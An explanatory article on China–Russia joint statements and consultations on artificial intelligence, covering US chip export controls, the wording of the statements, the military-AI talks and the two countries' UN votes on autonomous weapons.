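# China–Russia joint statements and consultations on artificial intelligence, including military AI

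## The statements, the forums and the technology restrictions behind them

Since 2023 China and Russia have included artificial intelligence (AI) in the joint statements that their presidents, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, sign when they meet. Since February 2024 the two governments have also announced consultations on military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. People who think the two countries are forming an AI bloc often cite these announcements. Judging the announcements requires knowing what kind of document a joint statement is and which foreign technology restrictions the two governments are complaining about.

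The main statements date from 21 March 2023, 16 May 2024, 8 May 2025 and 20 May 2026. On 8 May 2025 Xi and Putin also signed a statement on global strategic stability, which deals with nuclear weapons and related risks.

### What Xi and Putin sign

A joint statement is a political document, usually a long one, signed by both presidents and setting out positions they share. *Xi, Putin sign joint statement on enhancing comprehensive strategic coordination* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, records the latest signing, in Beijing. One visit can produce several texts. Xi told reporters the same day that the two countries would also issue a statement on a multipolar world (one with several centres of power), according to Xinhua's *习近平同俄罗斯总统普京茶叙* (2026). The statements cover a wide range of subjects, and the 2024 one has passages on Taiwan, natural gas, pork, soybeans and a research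 station on the Moon.

The originals are in Chinese and Russian, and most outsiders read them in English translation. The United Nations provides translations of the 2023 and 2024 statements. China's and Russia's representatives in New York sent the 2023 statement to the Secretary-General with a covering letter, published as *Letter dated 28 March 2023* (2023), and asked for it to be circulated to the General Assembly and the Security Council. They did the same for the 2024 statement with *Letter dated 4 June 2024* (2024). A circulated text receives a document number and a translation, but other member states do not vote on it or endorse it.

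Small differences in the English can therefore mislead. The UN translated the two countries' name for their relationship as "comprehensive partnership and strategic cooperation" in 2023 and as "comprehensive strategic partnership for cooperation" in 2024, though the Chinese phrase had not changed. Arguments based on a shift in wording need to be checked against the originals.

China and Russia take on no legal obligation by signing these statements. Canada's justice department defines a treaty as a legally binding written agreement between states, "whatever its particular designation", and a declaration as a text that is generally non-binding but may have political or moral force. A text's status therefore depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves, and in these statements the two sides mostly "note", "believe" and "intend". Oyarzabal (2026) argued to the International Law Commission,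 the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, that a joint communiqué of purely political declarations ranks below even a non-binding agreement, which at least contains some mutual commitment. The Commission is still working out the rules for non-binding agreements. Fife (2026) reported in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that its drafting committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions by June 2026. The Xi–Putin statements probably have elements of both categories, since a promise to hold regular joint naval patrols is more of a commitment than a shared opinion about world trends, though no court could enforce either.

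The two governments themselves distinguish between joint statements and legally binding agreements. In the 2026 statement, published in full in Xinhua's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2026), they call their 2001 Treaty of Good-Neighbourliness, Friendship and Cooperation the lasting "legal foundation" of the relationship and agree to extend it under its Article 25. They do not claim that status for the statement itself. In the strategic stability statement, according to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they call for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" against weapons in outer space.

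*A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (Przychodniak, 2025), a study for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, lists earlier joint statements from 1997, 2005 and 2008 and argues that the statements took on a special character under Xi. The recent ones share a structure: a view of the international situation, each country's approach to global problems, then joint action to change the international order. Przychodniak also found that the texts name China more often than Russia, and reads this as a sign of Chinese predominance. A word count is weak evidence for that, but the many references to Chinese policy initiatives are stronger evidence. The statements can also serve as a reply to critics. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) quoted an analysis that called the two countries' 2016 declaration on international law "a defensive political document", issued when Russia was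 accused of breaking that law in Crimea and China in the South China Sea.

### Close, but without an alliance

In 2023 China and Russia declared that their ties "surpass" the military-political alliances of the Cold War, are not confrontational and "are not directed against third countries". Their 2024 and 2026 statements use nearly the same formula, as does the prime ministers' October 2026 communiqué, published by Xinhua as *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）* (2026), which describes a relationship without alliance, confrontation, ideological lines or a third country as a target. By the prime ministers' account, the 2001 treaty commits each side not to use force or economic pressure against the other, and not to let a third country use its territory to harm the other. It does not commit either side to fight in the other's defence, as an alliance usually would.

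There is reason to doubt the claim about third countries. In the same documents the two governments condemn "hegemonism", by which they mean domination of other countries by one power, usually the United States, whether or not they name it. They also agreed in 2023 to hold regular joint sea and air patrols. Trade has grown too. China became Russia's largest trading partner after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts trade between them at around $228 billion. China calls itself neutral in the war but, according to the German broadcaster DW, has ignored Western calls to stop supplying high-tech parts to Russia's arms industry.

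The two governments' complaints are most alike on sanctions. In the 2024 statement they opposed attempts to restrict their "economic, technological and international space", along with sanctions that lack the Security Council's authority, which they elsewhere call unilateral coercive measures. Przychodniak notes that the two governments first described the sanctions as illegal that year, after vaguer objections in 2022 and 2023. In the 2026 statement, as summarised by Hubei Daily (2026), they also objected to secondary sanctions, which penalise firms in other countries for dealing with a sanctioned one. The measures that matter most for AI are export controls, which require sellers to get a licence before supplying listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers, or prohibit the supply entirely.

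### The controls on chips

Training and running large AI models takes many specialised chips, and American companies design most of the best ones. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export the most capable chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. A year later it closed some gaps, listed more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended those licence requirements to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Japan and the Netherlands, home to important makers of such equipment, tightened their own controls on it in 2023.

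Since November 2023 the rule on chips has applied according to where the recipient is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. An exporter needs a licence to send them to a China-headquartered firm's office in Singapore, for example. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised, after doubts arose about which rules BIS still enforced.

The doubts arose because policy has moved in both directions. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. In January 2026 BIS went further and relaxed its licensing policy for some chips bound for China, including Nvidia's H200. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a summary from an infrastructure company, describes the change from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions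 include outside laboratory tests of every shipment and a list of any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

Remote use was the large remaining gap. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent time on one in a data centre in Malaysia, and the controls on physical shipments did not stop it. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is meant to close that gap. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides the applications case by case. (The American documents speak of "Super Intelligence" or "SI", because an executive order replaced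 the term "artificial intelligence" in government use. They mean ordinary AI chips.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for training AI in 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, a small number compared with the many thousands of chips in the clusters companies use to train leading models. The threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work among them. Operators already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also added a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to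 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions.

Washington's stated purpose is national security. In the rule, BIS warns that advanced models could support an adversary's military and intelligence work, and it mentions weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. In its press release, BIS (2026) gives a narrower aim, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Morrison Foerster reads the policy since 2022 more broadly, as an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to build frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes". This seems right as a description of the effect, because the same cluster can train a customer-service chatbot or a model that picks out targets, and a licensing officer cannot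 easily tell which it will be. BIS therefore mostly sorts customers by the location of their headquarters. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat.

This also helps explain the two governments' objection in the 2024 statement to "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of one country's law to dealings abroad. Under the new rule, a Malaysian operator serving a Chinese customer from within Malaysia may need permission from the US government. American officials would answer that the chips use American technology, which comes with conditions, an argument that, like the Chinese and Russian one, is not specific to AI.

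Russia faces wider restrictions. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and other allies restricted its imports of semiconductors, computers, telecommunications equipment, sensors and other goods, and adopted a general policy of refusing licences. The controls were meant to deprive Russia's armed forces and arms industry of technology during the war, and any effect on AI was incidental. Russia is also on the American list of arms-embargoed countries, so the remote-access rule applies to Russian companies as well. The two governments share a grievance, but the policies behind it differ. The United States licenses some chips for China while trying to hold back its frontier AI, but it aims to cut Russia off almost completely.

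### Unequal partners

The restrictions also fall on two very different AI industries, China's and Russia's. In a Xinhua survey of May 2026, Hua (2026) reports that China and the United States led the month's progress in AI, with American companies ahead in frontier breakthroughs and Chinese ones standing out for low prices and practical use. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just permanently cut the price it charges outside programmers for its V4 Pro model by 75%. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, also treats the two countries as the two major AI powers. Both sources come from Chinese institutions, which have reason to favour this ranking, but few people outside China would rank Russia alongside China and the United States either.

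Russian developers rely on Chinese work. T-Bank, a large Russian online bank, built its 2025 model, T-Pro 2.0, on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). This example shows technology flowing from China to Russia, though one model can't measure the gap between the two countries. China also has the United States to consider as a partner. In May 2026, shortly before Putin's visit to Beijing, Xi and Donald Trump met in the city and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

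China has also supplied the main diplomatic programme, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list of policy papers from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates the text to 20 October. In the text, China calls for AI that serves people's welfare, equal rights to develop it and a larger UN role in governing it, and opposes the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold other countries back. Przychodniak wrongly counts the 2023 joint statement among those that endorse the Initiative, since Xi and Putin signed that statement seven months before the Initiative was announced.

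On 16 July 2026 Russia and China announced the launch of a world organisation for AI development to shape new international rules for the industry, according to Sputnik Arabic's *روسيا والصين تضعان قواعد عالمية جديدة للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media.

### The expert group in Geneva

States discuss weapons in a separate forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980. The Convention restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover subjects such as landmines and incendiary weapons, and each binds only the states that accept it. A 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. Governments agreed to it before any army had used such lasers on a large scale, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite it as a precedent. China, Russia and the United States are parties to the Convention.

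The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on an exact definition. In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in Geneva the following year. Despite its name, the group consists of delegations that speak for their governments. It discusses definitions, the law of war and possible rules, and reports to the parties, who alone can decide to negotiate a new protocol. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

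The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support, and delegates tend to soften drafts until nobody objects. Because there is no vote, it can also be unclear how many countries oppose a proposal, since some may keep quiet while another blocks it. In the UN General Assembly, by contrast, a majority can adopt a resolution over the objections of Russia, China or the United States. Its resolutions on weapons are nonbinding recommendations, but a recorded vote shows each government's position.

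## What the Xi–Putin statements say about AI

In February 2022, about three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Xi and Putin wrote in a joint statement that they paid great attention to AI governance and were ready for more dialogue on it (English text from USC US-China Institute, *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations, February 4, 2022*, 2022).

The 2023 statement went only slightly further. The UN's English version, which Dai and Nebenzia sent to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 28 March 2023 from the representatives*, 2023), has one sentence on the subject, in which the presidents "attach great importance to the regulation of artificial intelligence" and offer more exchanges and cooperation. The sentence sits between a passage on weapons in space and one on the security of information technology, which suggests that they saw AI partly as a security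 matter. AI appears once more, alongside 5G networks and the low-carbon economy, in a list of technological and manufacturing fields for "new models of cooperation". A separate statement on economic cooperation until 2030, which the presidents signed the same day, includes technology and innovation among its eight priority areas but does not mention AI.

By May 2024, the joint statement had two paragraphs devoted to AI. *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives* (Fu and Nebenzia, 2024) contains the text sent to the UN. In the first paragraph, the two governments agree to hold regular consultations, to cooperate on AI and open-source technology (software whose code anyone may use and change), and to support each other's AI conferences. They also agree to coordinate their positions when international bodies take up AI rules. Outsiders can check that last promise more easily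 than the others, because governments vote and speak in public at the UN. Russia also welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and China welcomed a set of Russian guidelines.

In the second paragraph, the two governments call for sharing the benefits of AI and for "proper handling of the military application of AI". This is the first reference to military AI in the main statements, and it commits neither government to much. The wording is vague enough that a government could sign it whether it wanted to ban autonomous weapons or buy more of them. The two governments end the paragraph by objecting to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct AI in other countries and block its supply chain. AI also appears in the statement's long list of economic projects, in the same item as software, data security and video games.

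### Military AI moves to another document

The AI passage of the main 2025 statement is mostly about governance and development. According to Xinhua's *China, Russia support UN's central role in AI governance* (2025), the two presidents backed a central role for the UN and stressed national sovereignty and each country's laws. They said that machine learning helps all countries develop and should not become a geopolitical tool for certain countries to maintain hegemony. They also promised to support each other in hosting the World AI Conference and the Global Digital Forum.

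The 2025 passage is less balanced than the 2024 one, in which each country welcomed something from the other. In 2025, according to Xinhua, Russia praised a Chinese-sponsored General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, welcomed a Chinese action plan on the same subject, and said it was willing to work through two bodies that China promotes. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions to use AI. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and may have chosen the parts favourable to Beijing, but the list of Chinese programmes is long enough that selective reporting alone probably doesn't explain the imbalance.

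Xi and Putin addressed military AI, which that passage omits, in the strategic stability statement they signed the same day. The official English text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), notes "the need for further cooperation on the issues of military application" of AI, both bilaterally and in specialised multilateral forums, "primarily" the expert group on LAWS in Geneva. The sentence comes after a complaint about AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, and before a passage on biological weapons.

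Cooperation "on the issues of" military AI can consist of exchanging views and preparing common positions for Geneva, without sharing any code. The choice of forum supports this reading, since delegations to the expert group discuss rules and do not develop weapons. The sentence neither announces joint military projects nor rules them out.

Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026), a newsletter on digital policy, summarises the 2026 statement as saying that the two countries intend to deepen collaboration on "the development and application of AI in military contexts", bilaterally and in the expert group. This may be a loose paraphrase of "issues of military application" rather than a large step beyond 2025, since the two channels are the same as in the strategic stability statement and Digital Watch was summarising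 a long document for a general audience. It would be unwise to infer a joint weapons programme from this wording.

According to Digital Watch, Xi and Putin said in 2026 that AI should serve universal development, and criticised states that use it to preserve or strengthen their global dominance. They promised to coordinate positions on AI research and policy in international organisations, and they plan to explore a mechanism for cooperation on software and promote open-source technology in key industries. The trade-press report *China, Russia pledge closer AI, cybersecurity ties during Putin Visit* (MLex, 2026) also mentions a pledge of closer cooperation on AI technologies.

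The table compares the four main statements. The 2026 column follows Digital Watch.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | One sentence on regulating AI | Regular consultations; coordinated positions in international bodies | Central role for the UN; respect for national sovereignty | Coordinated positions on AI research and policy |
| **Practical cooperation** | AI in a list of industrial fields | Open-source technology; support for each other's conferences | Work through Chinese-backed bodies; support for each other's conferences | Open-source technology; possible software mechanism |
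| **Restrictions** | General objections, none specific to AI | Against monopolies and coercive measures that obstruct others' AI | Against disrupting AI supply chains and using AI to keep hegemony | Against using AI to keep or extend dominance |
| **Military use** | Not mentioned | "Proper handling" | Only in the strategic stability statement | Cooperation bilaterally and in the expert group on LAWS |

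The presidents' visit in May 2026 also produced 40 cooperation documents, which Xinhua listed. They cover nuclear fusion, a cross-border railway, animal feed, film-making and many collaborations between news agencies. AI is less prominent in these documents than in the declaration. None has AI in its title, though some may include AI work, such as a memorandum on innovation between China's science ministry and Russia's economics ministry.

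### What changes between languages

The UN's English versions refer to "regulation" of AI in 2023 and "governance", a broader and softer idea, in 2024. This difference probably comes from translation rather than a change in the two governments' position. The English name for the China–Russia relationship follows the Russian phrasing in 2023 and the Chinese phrasing in 2024, so the UN probably translated the first text from Russian and the second from Chinese. Chinese officials use the word *zhili* (governance), which covers technical standards, company practice and international institutions as well as law. Russian has one word for regulation (*regulirovanie*) and another for management or governance (*upravlenie*), and Russian-language texts use both. Both words appear within the first few lines of an article by China's ambassador to Moscow that Xinhua published in Russian.

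"Machine learning" in the English report of the 2025 statement can also mislead. Strictly, the term covers only techniques by which computers learn from data, which is narrower than AI. Here it is best read as a synonym for AI, because Xi and Putin can hardly have meant to allow other kinds of AI to be used as tools of hegemony.

"Hegemony" has long been a standard term of condemnation in Chinese political language, but its target has changed. When China and the United States declared their opposition to hegemony in the Asia-Pacific in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the target was the Soviet Union. English summaries often use "dominance" or "domination" instead, which does not carry the same accusation. Reuters' *Russia, China in warning over return to 'law of the jungle'* (2026), for instance, describes the separate 2026 declaration on a multipolar world as condemning attempts to "dominate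 global affairs" in the spirit of the colonial era.

### The prime ministers and the new organisation

The prime ministers, Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin, were more specific in October 2026. Their communiqué, as published by Xinhua, refers to an action plan between the two countries' standards agencies. The agencies are to align and recognise each other's standards, and jointly draft international ones, in six fields, including AI, farming, car-making, and oil and gas. A technical standard might set out how to test a model or how to describe its training data. This work could have practical effects, because a Russian buyer who accepts Chinese test results has one less reason to look for other suppliers.

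The two governments also intend to track the development of AI together and share their experience of regulating it, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper. The summary of the meeting released by Xinhua mentions AI, biotechnology and the digital economy as sources of future growth, after established fields such as energy, transport links and finance. China Daily named AI in its headline, *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026).

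Russia has also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 as a way to promote its ideas on AI governance. China, Russia and 27 other countries signed the founding agreement around the time of a conference held in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July 2026, according to the Chinese ambassador's article in Xinhua. An agreement that creates an intergovernmental organisation is normally a treaty, so Russia's signature probably carries more legal weight than anything on AI in the joint statements, even if the duties of membership turn out to be light.

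The two countries describe Russia's part differently. *Russia and China Move to Shape a Fairer Global AI Order* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a joint project for equal access and "technological sovereignty", as opposed to control by a few Western governments and technology companies. The ambassador, writing for a Russian tabloid, praised the two countries' common position but credited the organisation to China's initiative. In June, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had also listed the organisation among China's own contributions, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Russia is a founding member, but there is little sign that it helped design the organisation.

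In 2025, Russia offered to work with both the UN group of friends on AI capacity-building and a Chinese centre for AI cooperation with BRICS, the group of emerging economies named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A group of friends is an informal club of member states that promotes a subject at the UN. China and Zambia co-chaired the AI group's meeting in New York on 5 May 2026, which more than 120 representatives attended, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation in AI* (2026).

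### From hegemony to supply chains and back

In 2023 Xi and Putin opposed "all forms of hegemony" in a passage about the international system as a whole. They already objected to economic decoupling and to restrictions on information and communications technologies, but they did not connect the technology restrictions to AI. This is a little surprising, since the United States had imposed chip controls on China five months earlier.

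The complaint about AI first appeared in the 2024 statement, and its language came from China. The objection to technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures repeats, almost word for word, a passage in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month Washington tightened its chip controls. The two governments also criticise "small yard, high fence" barriers, using the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a small number of technologies.

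In 2025 the presidents repeated the point about supply chains and added that certain countries' motive was to use AI to maintain their hegemony. This combines two accusations: that a country uses AI to dominate others, for example through surveillance or better weapons, and that it withholds AI from others so that they stay behind. The export controls are evidence only for the second. The 2026 wording, as summarised by Digital Watch, is closer to the first. Taken literally, it would apply to any major power with an ambitious military AI programme, including China and Russia.

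### Do the controls deny AI to others?

China and Russia argue, roughly, that AI helps economies grow and that every country has a right to develop. In their view, the United States can decide who gets the chips that advanced AI needs, and its controls hold back other countries' development because they restrict civilian as well as military work.

American officials have supplied some of the evidence. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries could have good discussions about AI "because we are in the lead", according to Digital Watch. Trump postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity the same month because he did not want new rules to weaken America's edge over China. The United States also reportedly planned to tell countries in a US-led AI partnership not to join competing arrangements, which would give small countries grounds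 for complaint if the report was accurate. When a journalist asked about the plan in August, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, replied that China opposed bloc confrontation in AI and that countries had a right to choose their partners, according to Xinhua.

The weakest part of the argument is the phrase "other countries". The controls fall hardest on China and Russia, and most developing countries can still buy American chips, though sales to some of them need a licence. The statements present a grievance that is mainly China's and Russia's as one shared by the whole developing world.

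The United States replies that the controls protect security, because the same chips have military uses. China and Russia conceded part of this when they reaffirmed, in the 2024 statement and again in the strategic stability statement, their duties to control exports under the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They object to what the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text calls "self-serving use" of export controls to contain other states, rather than to export controls in principle. They also placed military AI in a document about nuclear risk, which makes it hard for them to maintain that AI is only a matter of development.

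The main disagreement is about how much export controls should cover. No treaty lists AI chips, so the United States and its allies decide which ones are dangerous, and those they exclude cannot appeal. Interfax's *Russia, China agree not to apply trade-restrictive measures in carbon pricing* (2026) reports that the two trade ministers signed a statement on the day of the 2026 summit criticising the use of trade policy "to achieve political goals". According to *China and Russia signed a joint statement to jointly support open trade* (2026), from the minor news site GMT8 Press, they also opposed trade restrictions made in the name of national security. But a government that fears a rival's army will regard staying ahead in AI as part of its security, while the rival will regard the same policy as an attempt at domination, and Bessent's remark fits both descriptions.

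China and Russia also restrict exports themselves. China's 2020 export control law lists protecting national security among its purposes. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it limits sales of both the metals and the equipment for processing them. Digital Watch reports that after the Trump–Xi summit, the White House said China would address American concerns about both. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to re-export goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It planned to review applications case by case when the goods would be used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. The rules, which the ministry suspended a month later during a trade truce, closely resembled the "long-arm jurisdiction"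 that the two presidents had condemned in 2024. Russia has restricted fewer exports, since it has less to withhold, but in 2022 it began requiring special permission to export neon and other gases that chipmakers use.

None of this makes the complaint false, since the American controls do slow civilian AI in China and Russia, whatever Beijing does with its rare earths. The two governments could also say that they were retaliating, which in China's case is at least partly true. But if they justify their own restrictions by pointing to who imposed them first, they can no longer claim that such restrictions are illegitimate in themselves.

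## The consultations on military AI and the two countries' record at the UN

China and Russia have announced two rounds of talks devoted to military AI, in Beijing on 1 February 2024 and in Moscow on 20 November 2025. Almost all public information about them comes from read-outs, the summaries governments publish after meetings, and most of the detail comes from the Russian side.

### Two rounds of talks

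The main source for the Beijing round is the Russian Foreign Ministry's six-sentence press release, *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024). Officials compared their assessments of the field, discussed each country's military doctrine and initiatives on AI, and paid particular attention to coordinating in the expert group on LAWS. The ministry called the format "inter-agency", which suggests that people from outside the foreign ministries took part. However, Zhou noted in a South China Morning Post report, *Russia and China compare notes on 'military use of artificial intelligence'*, that Moscow did not say which officials were involved.

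The ministry said the meeting had confirmed the "proximity" of the two countries' approaches. Zhou translated the same word as "closeness", while a report by the state news agency TASS, *Russia, China discussed approaches to military application of AI*, used "similarity". "Similarity" is a stronger claim, because two approaches can be close and still differ on the point that matters.

The Moscow round was better documented. According to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*, Konstantin Vorontsov led the Russian delegation and Li Chijiang led the Chinese one. Both were deputy heads of their foreign ministries' arms control departments. They discussed bilateral cooperation and cooperation in international forums, again including the expert group. This time the Russian ministry reported "a high level of mutual understanding" and a shared interest in more dialogue.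 Taken literally, mutual understanding is weaker than proximity, since rivals can also understand each other, but diplomats draw on a small set of such phrases and the change may mean nothing.

Neither government appears to have announced a third round in 2026, but they held three other consultations that year where military AI might have come up. In February, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov discussed nuclear and arms control questions in Beijing, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026) does not mention AI. Officials responsible for cyber affairs met in Geneva on 6 May and discussed AI only in terms of its effect on cybersecurity, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Held a New Round of Bilateral Consultation* (2026). The defence ministries held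 a strategic consultation by video on 26 November, and Xinhua's *Chinese, Russian militaries hold strategic consultation via video link* (2026) does not mention AI.

### Two accounts of the same day

Beijing described the February 2024 talks differently. The Chinese statement, as quoted by the technology site The Decoder, said the two sides had held consultations on "outer space security, biosecurity and artificial intelligence". It did not mention military use. *China-Taiwan Weekly Update, February 8, 2024* (2024), from the American think tank ISW, gives both versions but also takes the Chinese one second-hand, from the South China Morning Post.

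Interfax's *Moscow, Beijing discuss space, biological security* reported that Russian and Chinese officials also held talks in Beijing on 1 February about space and biological security. Moscow announced these talks separately from those on AI, while Beijing seems to have covered the whole day in one summary. This explains part of the difference between the two accounts, and the Chinese list was probably not an attempt to play down AI by placing it among other subjects.

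The missing word "military" is harder to explain this way, because Beijing does not treat the subject as secret. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of activities includes a December 2021 position paper on regulating military AI. The list, which runs to April 2024, also includes consultations with France, the Netherlands and Pakistan, and a 2023 round with Russia on information security, but not the talks of February 2024. A later version, *Activities*, omits the Moscow round, though it lists a workshop in Guangzhou on biological weapons from the same day. These English-language lists are selective, so an omission proves little. Still, the omissions are consistent with China being willing to discuss military AI with Russia but less keen to publicize it while Western governments were accusing China of supplying Russia's arms industry. Russia had a reason to publicize the talks, since discussing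 an advanced military technology with China makes it look less isolated.

This reticence did not last. The 2024 Russian press release ends by noting a need for close coordination in this area, bilaterally and on specialised multilateral platforms, "primarily" the expert group. Fifteen months later, nearly the same words appeared in the strategic stability statement, which Xi signed.

Neither government has published an agenda, any paper that the delegations exchanged, or any point on which they disagreed. "Doctrinal attitudes" could mean a frank discussion of how each army plans to use AI or two officials reading out documents that were already public. The announcements do show that the 2025 talks were between arms control diplomats, whose job is to prepare positions for forums like those in Geneva. Joint weapons development would more likely go through the defence ministries and arms-export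 agencies. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that Dmitry Shugaev, who heads Russia's agency for military cooperation with other countries, said in November 2026 that Russia and China might soon begin producing arms together. If that includes AI weapons, the read-outs on military AI probably won't mention them.

### How they voted

The claim that the two countries' approaches are close can be checked against their votes at the UN. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the General Assembly's First Committee, in which every member state has a seat, and then to the full Assembly for a final vote. The table shows the number of votes for, votes against and abstentions in the full Assembly, except in the last row.

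| Resolution | Result | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAWS, December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | Abstained |
| LAWS, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Against | Not against |
| Military AI, December 2024 | 159–2–5 | Against | Not against |
| LAWS, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against |
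| LAWS, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

"Not against" means that China did not vote against a resolution but may have voted for it, abstained or been absent. The entry "For" is inferred from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists every state that opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI or abstained. China is on neither list, so it voted in favour unless it was absent.

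Russia voted against these resolutions even though their demands were modest. The 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", and the one on military AI set up three days of informal talks. When Russia cast its first such vote in 2023, it said the text was meant to undermine what states had built under the Convention, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

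In 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing all three resolutions. It had voted for the earlier texts on LAWS and military AI, but under the Trump administration it described the new one on military AI as a step on an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia therefore voted with the United States, not China, on the three texts that dealt most directly with military AI that year. Opposition has not grown much beyond Russia and the United States. In committee, the resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour in October 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, compared with 156 at the same stage a year earlier.

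China and Russia have voted together and made joint proposals at the UN on other weapons issues, but they have done nothing comparable on military AI. On the day of the 2025 votes, they were two of five states to oppose a resolution on a roadmap towards a world without nuclear weapons. In 2008 they jointly introduced a draft treaty against weapons in space, and the Assembly still passes resolutions that build on it.

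China and Russia's written positions differ enough to explain why they voted differently. The two governments could still have coordinated the split, with Russia taking the blame for blocking while China abstained and looked reasonable. That would suit both of them, but no public evidence points to such an arrangement.

### What each country wants from the expert group

China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it proposed banning the unacceptable ones, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control for their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expected. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous so long as people keep control and can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five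 features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing, because no sensible army wants a weapon it can't switch off. China's position still favours new law, but such a treaty would barely restrict its own programmes.

Russia opposes new law on weapons that use AI. Vorontsov, who had led the Russian side in Moscow five months earlier, addressed the UN Disarmament Commission, which drafts recommendations by consensus, in April 2026. He said that he saw no convincing grounds for new limits or bans on these weapons, and that the existing law of war needed no revision. He also argued that they could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state or moral and religious attitudes, though many people who worry about autonomous weapons would consider a soldier's moral attitudes a safeguard.

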